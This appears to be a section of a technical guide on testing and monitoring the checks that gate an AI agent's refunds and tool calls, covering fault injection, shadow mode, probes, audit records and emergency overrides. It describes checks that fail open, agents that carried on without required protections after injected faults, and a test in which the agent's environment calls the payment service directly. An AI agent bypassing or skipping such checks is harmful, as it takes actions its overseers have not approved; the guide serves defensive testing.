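The shop's route list includes a control for each way to move money, but the shop still has to test that the controls work. It does this by deliberately breaking each check and seeing what happens, a method engineers call fault injection. It also has to keep monitoring the checks, because one that passed its tests can later stop working without raising an error.

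### A test plan

This plan is for the shop's refund check, which should fail closed and put refunds in a queue for staff.

| Failure | How to produce it in a test system | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check crashes | Stop the decision point, then request a refund | No payment, and the refund joins the queue | No entry at the payment service, and "check unavailable" in the log |
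| The check never starts | Misspell the path to the check | No payment | No entry at the payment service, and an alert |
| Slow reply | Delay the verdict to just under the time limit, then just over | Under the limit, a normal verdict. Over it, no payment, even if a late "allow" arrives | Times of the timeout and the late verdict, and no payment after either |
| Malformed reply | Return empty text, broken JSON, a paragraph of reasoning, and "no" in place of "No" | No payment for any of them | "Unreadable reply" or "deny" in the log, never "allow" |
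| Missing facts | Have the order database report success but return no data | No payment | The missing price in the verdict's log entry |
| Overload | Send five times the normal traffic, then one very long message | Refunds wait, and service recovers when traffic falls | An "allow" verdict for every payment |
| Expired credentials | Give the decision point an expired login for the order database | No payment | An alert that names the credential |
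| Loss of the policy source | Block the connection to it, restart the decision point, then wait past the expiry time | The stored policy applies until it expires, then refunds stop | The policy revision on each verdict |
| Bad policy data | Publish a policy with a blank field | The previous revision stays in force | An unchanged revision, and an alert about the rejected update |
| Bypass | Call the payment service from a script in the agent's environment | The payment service refuses | The refusal in the payment service's log |

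Standard tools can produce many of these faults. Envoy's *Fault Injection* describes a filter that delays, aborts or slows down a chosen percentage of requests. Setting it to 100 percent imitates an outage, while 5 percent tests how the system handles occasional failures and retries. A network filter can't imitate a check that runs out of memory, so the tester also has to stop the real process.

Tests of slow replies should use the production time limits. Envoy's *External Authorization* filter waits 200 milliseconds for a verdict by default. A check that normally takes 300 milliseconds would almost always miss that limit, so the filter would block nearly every request if set to fail closed, or let nearly every request through unchecked if set to fail open. The time limit of the program that sent the request also matters. SysEleven, a cloud provider, warns about setups in which that program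 and the check both time out after 30 seconds. Failing open doesn't help then, because the program cancels the request just as the check times out.

Malformed replies deserve several tests because many programs handle them badly. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model, and found code that fails open on an invalid reply in 30 of the systems. One of these, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request to the model fails, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would stop the call if the check reported an error, but the check never reports one. STORM, a program that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic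 only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves it.

A reply can also be well formed but empty. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents by replacing tool results with four kinds of empty or incomplete data, all returned with a success code and no error. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test kit for agents, includes a similar fault, which an agent passes by treating an empty reply as missing information, not as a negative result. By that standard, an empty fraud record at the shop would mean that nobody knows whether the customer has committed fraud.

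Tests should measure what happened in the outside world, because a policy engine's verdict or a completed task can be misleading. Weng and colleagues found that the policy engine in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, denied a click in every run, but the code that performed clicks never read the decision. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, injected faults into agents' workflows, for example by making a scan fail before a file upload. Agents continued without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs with faults targeted at protection services, compared with 9 of 247 with random faults. In 39 of those 50 runs the agent still completed its task, so a test that checked only task success would have missed the failure. The higher rate under targeted faults is also a reason to break the checks themselves, not just randomly chosen servers.

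### What a clean run proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 fault tests and no unchecked refund gets through. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials, this limit is about 1 percent. The shop handles 200 refunds an hour, so two could still go through unchecked in every hour of an outage. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

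The calculation assumes independent trials that resemble real failures. Sending the same message to the same crashed check 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. One trial is enough to find a mistyped path, because it fails every time. Repetition is most useful for faults that depend on timing or load, and the trials should differ in the message, the moment of the failure and the amount of traffic.

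Ma and colleagues also tested a defense that checks the required protections immediately before each sensitive action. They observed no violations in 576 scheduled runs with enforcement and 97 in the 288 runs without it. By the same formula, the true violation rate with enforcement could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, or higher if runs with the same model tend to fail together. An attacker can also look for conditions that the tests didn't cover.

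### Shadow mode before blocking

A check that handles its own failures correctly may still block legitimate requests during normal operation. Running it in shadow mode first shows which real requests it would have blocked. At PayPal, usage tracking is always on, and a separate switch controls whether limits block anything. Pilot programs, which try out a policy on small groups, have their own switch, which can be set to off, shadow or authoritative.

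Sasidharan and colleagues had particular reason to be careful with budgets, because a new limit counts money already spent in the current period. If an administrator set a monthly limit of $500 on the 20th, anyone who had already spent $600 would lose access at once. Shadow mode lets users and administrators see how close people are to the limit before it takes effect. Once the limit is active, PayPal can also send a warning at, say, 90 percent of the allowance.

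Shadow mode is a poor test of failure handling. If the system doesn't wait for the check's verdict, a check that takes three seconds causes no delay, and a crash doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The shop should repeat its fault tests once the check can block.

The main danger is leaving a check in shadow mode. It still returns verdicts and fills a dashboard with violations without blocking anything, so users have no reason to complain. PayPal enables spending rules by default because a limit that someone forgot to enable would do nothing, but the enforcement switch still determines whether an enabled rule blocks. Each check in shadow mode should have an owner and an end date. On that date, the owner should get an alert and decide whether to turn on blocking. Turning it on automatically could cause an outage if nobody has reviewed the verdicts.

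### Counting requests without a verdict

Error counts don't include checks that never ran, such as those skipped in a bypass. A better measure is the number of requests that took effect without a recorded verdict.

For the shop, let *E* be the set of refunds that the payment service made, and *V* the set of refunds with a recorded "allow". The shop needs to track the size of *E* \ *V*, the set of refunds made without a recorded "allow". Comparing totals isn't enough, because both could be 1,000 even if ten refunds went out without a verdict and ten approved refunds never went out. The shop has to match individual refunds, so the same request number must appear in both records. Matching also catches refunds that went out despite a "deny".

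Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes much of the record an operator needs to monitor the enforcement layer. Each log entry has a decision number and the revision of the policy that produced the verdict. But if the operator sets a rate limit for logging, the engine drops entries above it. A missing entry may mean either that the log is incomplete or that the request bypassed the policy check, and the operator needs to find out which.

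Envoy's authorization filter has separate counters for allowed requests, denied requests and errors. It also has two especially useful counters, one for requests it let through after an error because it was set to fail open, and one for requests that passed because someone had disabled the filter on that route. Envoy's External Processing filter, the type PayPal uses, has similar counters for timeouts and ignored errors. None of these counters includes requests that never reached Envoy, so the list of effects has to come from the service that carries them out.

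An outdated policy needs its own alert because its verdicts look normal. Styra's management software for Open Policy Agent reports an error if an engine hasn't updated its policy bundle within five minutes.

### A record that outlasts the failure

Matching requests to verdicts works only if the records survive the outage. PayPal originally queued usage records in the control service's memory. The queue lost records during shutdowns and after repeated failed attempts to send them, which is when an investigator most needs them.

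Envoy's access log, which replaced the queue, avoids this weakness. The control service adds details such as the caller and the model, but Envoy writes the entry even without these details. A separate program on the same machine collects the entries and forwards them to a data warehouse. If it sends an entry twice, the warehouse removes the duplicate using a request number that the gateway generates and callers can't choose.

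Envoy writes its buffered entries every few seconds, so a sudden crash or the failure of a whole machine can still lose the last few seconds of records. This is far better than losing an unlimited number of records without anyone noticing. PayPal ran the old and new systems in parallel so that engineers could compare them.

The engineers also found that a record can lack important information. Envoy silently drops the extra data that the control service sends unless its configuration explicitly permits that data. Every column that depended on the data was empty, and the engineers discovered the problem only through an end-to-end test with a real copy of Envoy. The usage record that Sasidharan and colleagues describe also has no field for the policy revision, so a team that used such a record to monitor verdicts would want to add one.

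### Probes that must be blocked

Counting missing verdicts doesn't catch every failure. Gemini CLI's safety check would record an "allow" for each request even if its model never answered. The shop can catch this with a probe, a test request sent regularly that the check must block, such as a 10,000-euro refund on a test order. If the refund goes through, the check isn't working. Using a test account should keep that refund harmless.

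If a probe runs every 60 seconds and the system receives 2,000 requests a second, up to 120,000 requests (60 × 2,000) can pass between a failure and the next probe. If the alert waits for two failed probes to avoid false alarms, that number doubles to 240,000. Probing every 10 seconds and alerting on the first failure reduces it to 20,000.

Probes take longer to detect a check that fails only sometimes. If the check misses a random share *q* of requests, detection takes 1/*q* probes on average. When *q* is 1 percent, that is 100 probes, or 100 minutes. The check misses only 20 requests a second in that time, so the average number of unchecked requests is again 120,000. If the fault starts just after a probe, the average is (60/*q*) × 2,000*q* = 120,000 for any *q*, so an intermittent fault lets through as many unchecked requests before detection as a complete one, but over a longer time.

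Blocked probes can also be misleading, because a fail-closed check that crashes blocks everything, including the 10,000-euro refund. The shop should therefore send a small test refund that must succeed, and confirm that the large one failed because of the refund limit, not because the check was unavailable.

Probes have to take the same route as real requests. If the check handles probes differently because they carry a special label, it may pass the test without screening real traffic. Each route on the shop's list and each replica needs its own probe. If requests go to 20 replicas at random, one probe a minute reaches each replica only about once every 20 minutes.

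### What a status page leaves out

Customers who use an outside vendor's check may learn from the vendor's status page that it has failed. At 16:31 UTC on 27 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" in a service that screens prompts to customers' AI applications. Three minutes later, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix.

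Customers could learn from these posts which feature had a problem and that Cloudflare knew about it. They couldn't learn the share of requests affected, the regions, or what happened to a prompt when detection failed. The listed start time was also the time of the first post, so the failures may have begun earlier. In June 2025, for example, Google posted its first public notice about an hour after its crashes began.

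The effect of a detection failure on a customer depends on the value the customer's rules receive. According to Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*, the service sets a field to true if it finds an unsafe topic, and customers can write rules that use the field. If a failed detection leaves the field false or empty, a rule that blocks only on "true" lets the prompt through. If the failure is a false alarm, the same rule blocks a harmless prompt.

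Customers can also check their own traffic, where a sudden drop in the share of flagged prompts would suggest missed detections. If one detection in ten was failing, a customer who sent an unsafe probe every minute would have had a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one failure within ten minutes. The customer would also have a time from which to start reviewing prompts, without relying on the start time in the notice.

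### Restarting and reviewing

When a fail-closed check recovers, the requests that waited for it can overload it again. Suppose a gateway normally receives 2,000 requests a second and its check can handle 2,500. After a 10-minute outage, 1.2 million requests are waiting, and clearing them with the spare capacity of 500 a second takes 40 minutes. If callers send each new request three times, arrivals rise to 6,000 a second and the queue keeps growing.

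The operator should admit waiting requests gradually, discard those whose callers have given up, and make programs wait for random intervals before retrying. PayPal's gateway automatically retries a model call at most once, and only after a connection failure or a "service unavailable" reply. Waiting actions such as refunds also need to be checked again, since the facts may have changed.

If the check failed open, someone has to review what passed. Gatekeeper, a policy tool for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines), does part of this automatically. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that the tool fails open by default and relies on a later audit to find forbidden items that got into the cluster. Styra advises against keeping observe-only rules in a policy that needs this kind of cleanup, because violations of those rules get mixed up with items the policy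 should have blocked.

An audit works well in Kubernetes because the forbidden item is usually still there to remove. But the shop can't take back a leaked address, and it may not be able to recover a refund. It should review irreversible actions first, while it may still be able to warn a customer or stop a payment.

A later content check also needs the original text. PayPal's metrics service doesn't store the message content it receives, which protects privacy but makes its data unusable for such a check. One compromise is to keep encrypted copies only of requests that passed without a verdict, and delete them after a few days.

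### A check that blocks its own repair

Kubernetes also shows how failing closed can prevent recovery. Every change to a cluster goes through its API server, which can send the change to an outside service, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes the `failurePolicy` setting, which determines what happens if the webhook times out or returns an unrecognized error. `Fail`, the default, rejects the change, and `Ignore` lets it continue. The time limit is 10 seconds by default and can be set from 1 to 30 seconds.

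Suppose a webhook runs inside the cluster it protects, with `failurePolicy` set to `Fail`. If the cluster loses all its machines, the webhook stops. An administrator then can't add a machine, because the API server needs the webhook's approval and the webhook needs a machine to run on. Gatekeeper's documentation calls this an admission deadlock.

Less drastic failures can have the same result. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that accepts only programs with a certain label but doesn't have that label itself. If the machine running one copy fails, a surviving copy blocks the replacement from starting. Two webhooks that check each other can also prevent each other from restarting. In an outage that Venafi described, a webhook didn't respond during a cluster upgrade, so the API server couldn't save a setting it needed to pass its health check. The server kept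 crashing, and the upgrade stopped.

Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations through admission webhooks, so an administrator can delete a faulty webhook's configuration, repair the cluster and then restore the check. According to Gatekeeper's documentation, this may fail if another program automatically recreates deleted configurations. Operators need to learn, before an emergency, how to pause that program.

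It is better to prevent the deadlock, and Kubernetes recommends doing this by excluding the webhook's own part of the cluster from its checks. Finding every other dependency is harder, because even an ordinary-looking configuration item may hold a lock that the cluster needs to operate. Changes in an excluded area also bypass the check, so only trusted people should be able to make them.

For webhooks that modify requests, Kubernetes recommends failing open and having a separate check validate the result. An AI gateway could do the same with a model that removes card numbers from prompts. If that model crashes, a simple pattern check could still block any prompt that contains a card number and let other prompts through.

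An AI enforcement layer can deadlock in a similar way. If the shop's engineers use a coding agent to repair servers, and its tool-call gate depends on a broken server, the agent can't run the repair. The engineers need a way to log in and fix the server without relying on the agent or its gateway. The shop can test this by switching off the whole test system and starting it again from nothing.

### Emergency overrides

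Sometimes waiting for a repair would do more harm than letting a few people skip the check. Kubernetes documents a "breakglass" rule for such cases. The API server skips a particular webhook for anyone with special permission to bypass it. Because the API server evaluates the rule itself, the override works even when the webhook is down.

In the documented example, the permission to skip the check does not expire and is not limited to emergencies. If an administrator gives it to an everyday account, that account's routine changes also skip the check. A separate emergency account that people can use only for a limited time is safer.

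The shop could apply these rules to its refund check:

- **Who may use it.** Either of two named managers can start an override for 15 minutes, but extending it requires the other's approval.
- **What it covers.** Staff can issue refunds of up to 50 euros by hand. The agent gets no extra permissions.
- **How it ends.** The enforcement point stores the end time and applies it without contacting the decision point, which may still be down.
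- **What the shop records.** The log includes who started the override, why, when it ends and every refund that used it.

Some systems already keep parts of such a record. Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* include a note on requests exempt from its built-in security check, stating whether the exemption was for the user, the part of the cluster or the way the program runs. PayPal saves each policy change and its audit record in a single database operation, so a change can't take effect without a record.

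However, that method could cause another deadlock during an emergency override if the database has failed. The shop should write override records to an independent log and alert other managers whenever an override starts. Deleting a webhook configuration needs the same precautions because it removes the check for everyone until somebody restores the configuration. The alert should continue until a probe confirms that the check is blocking again.
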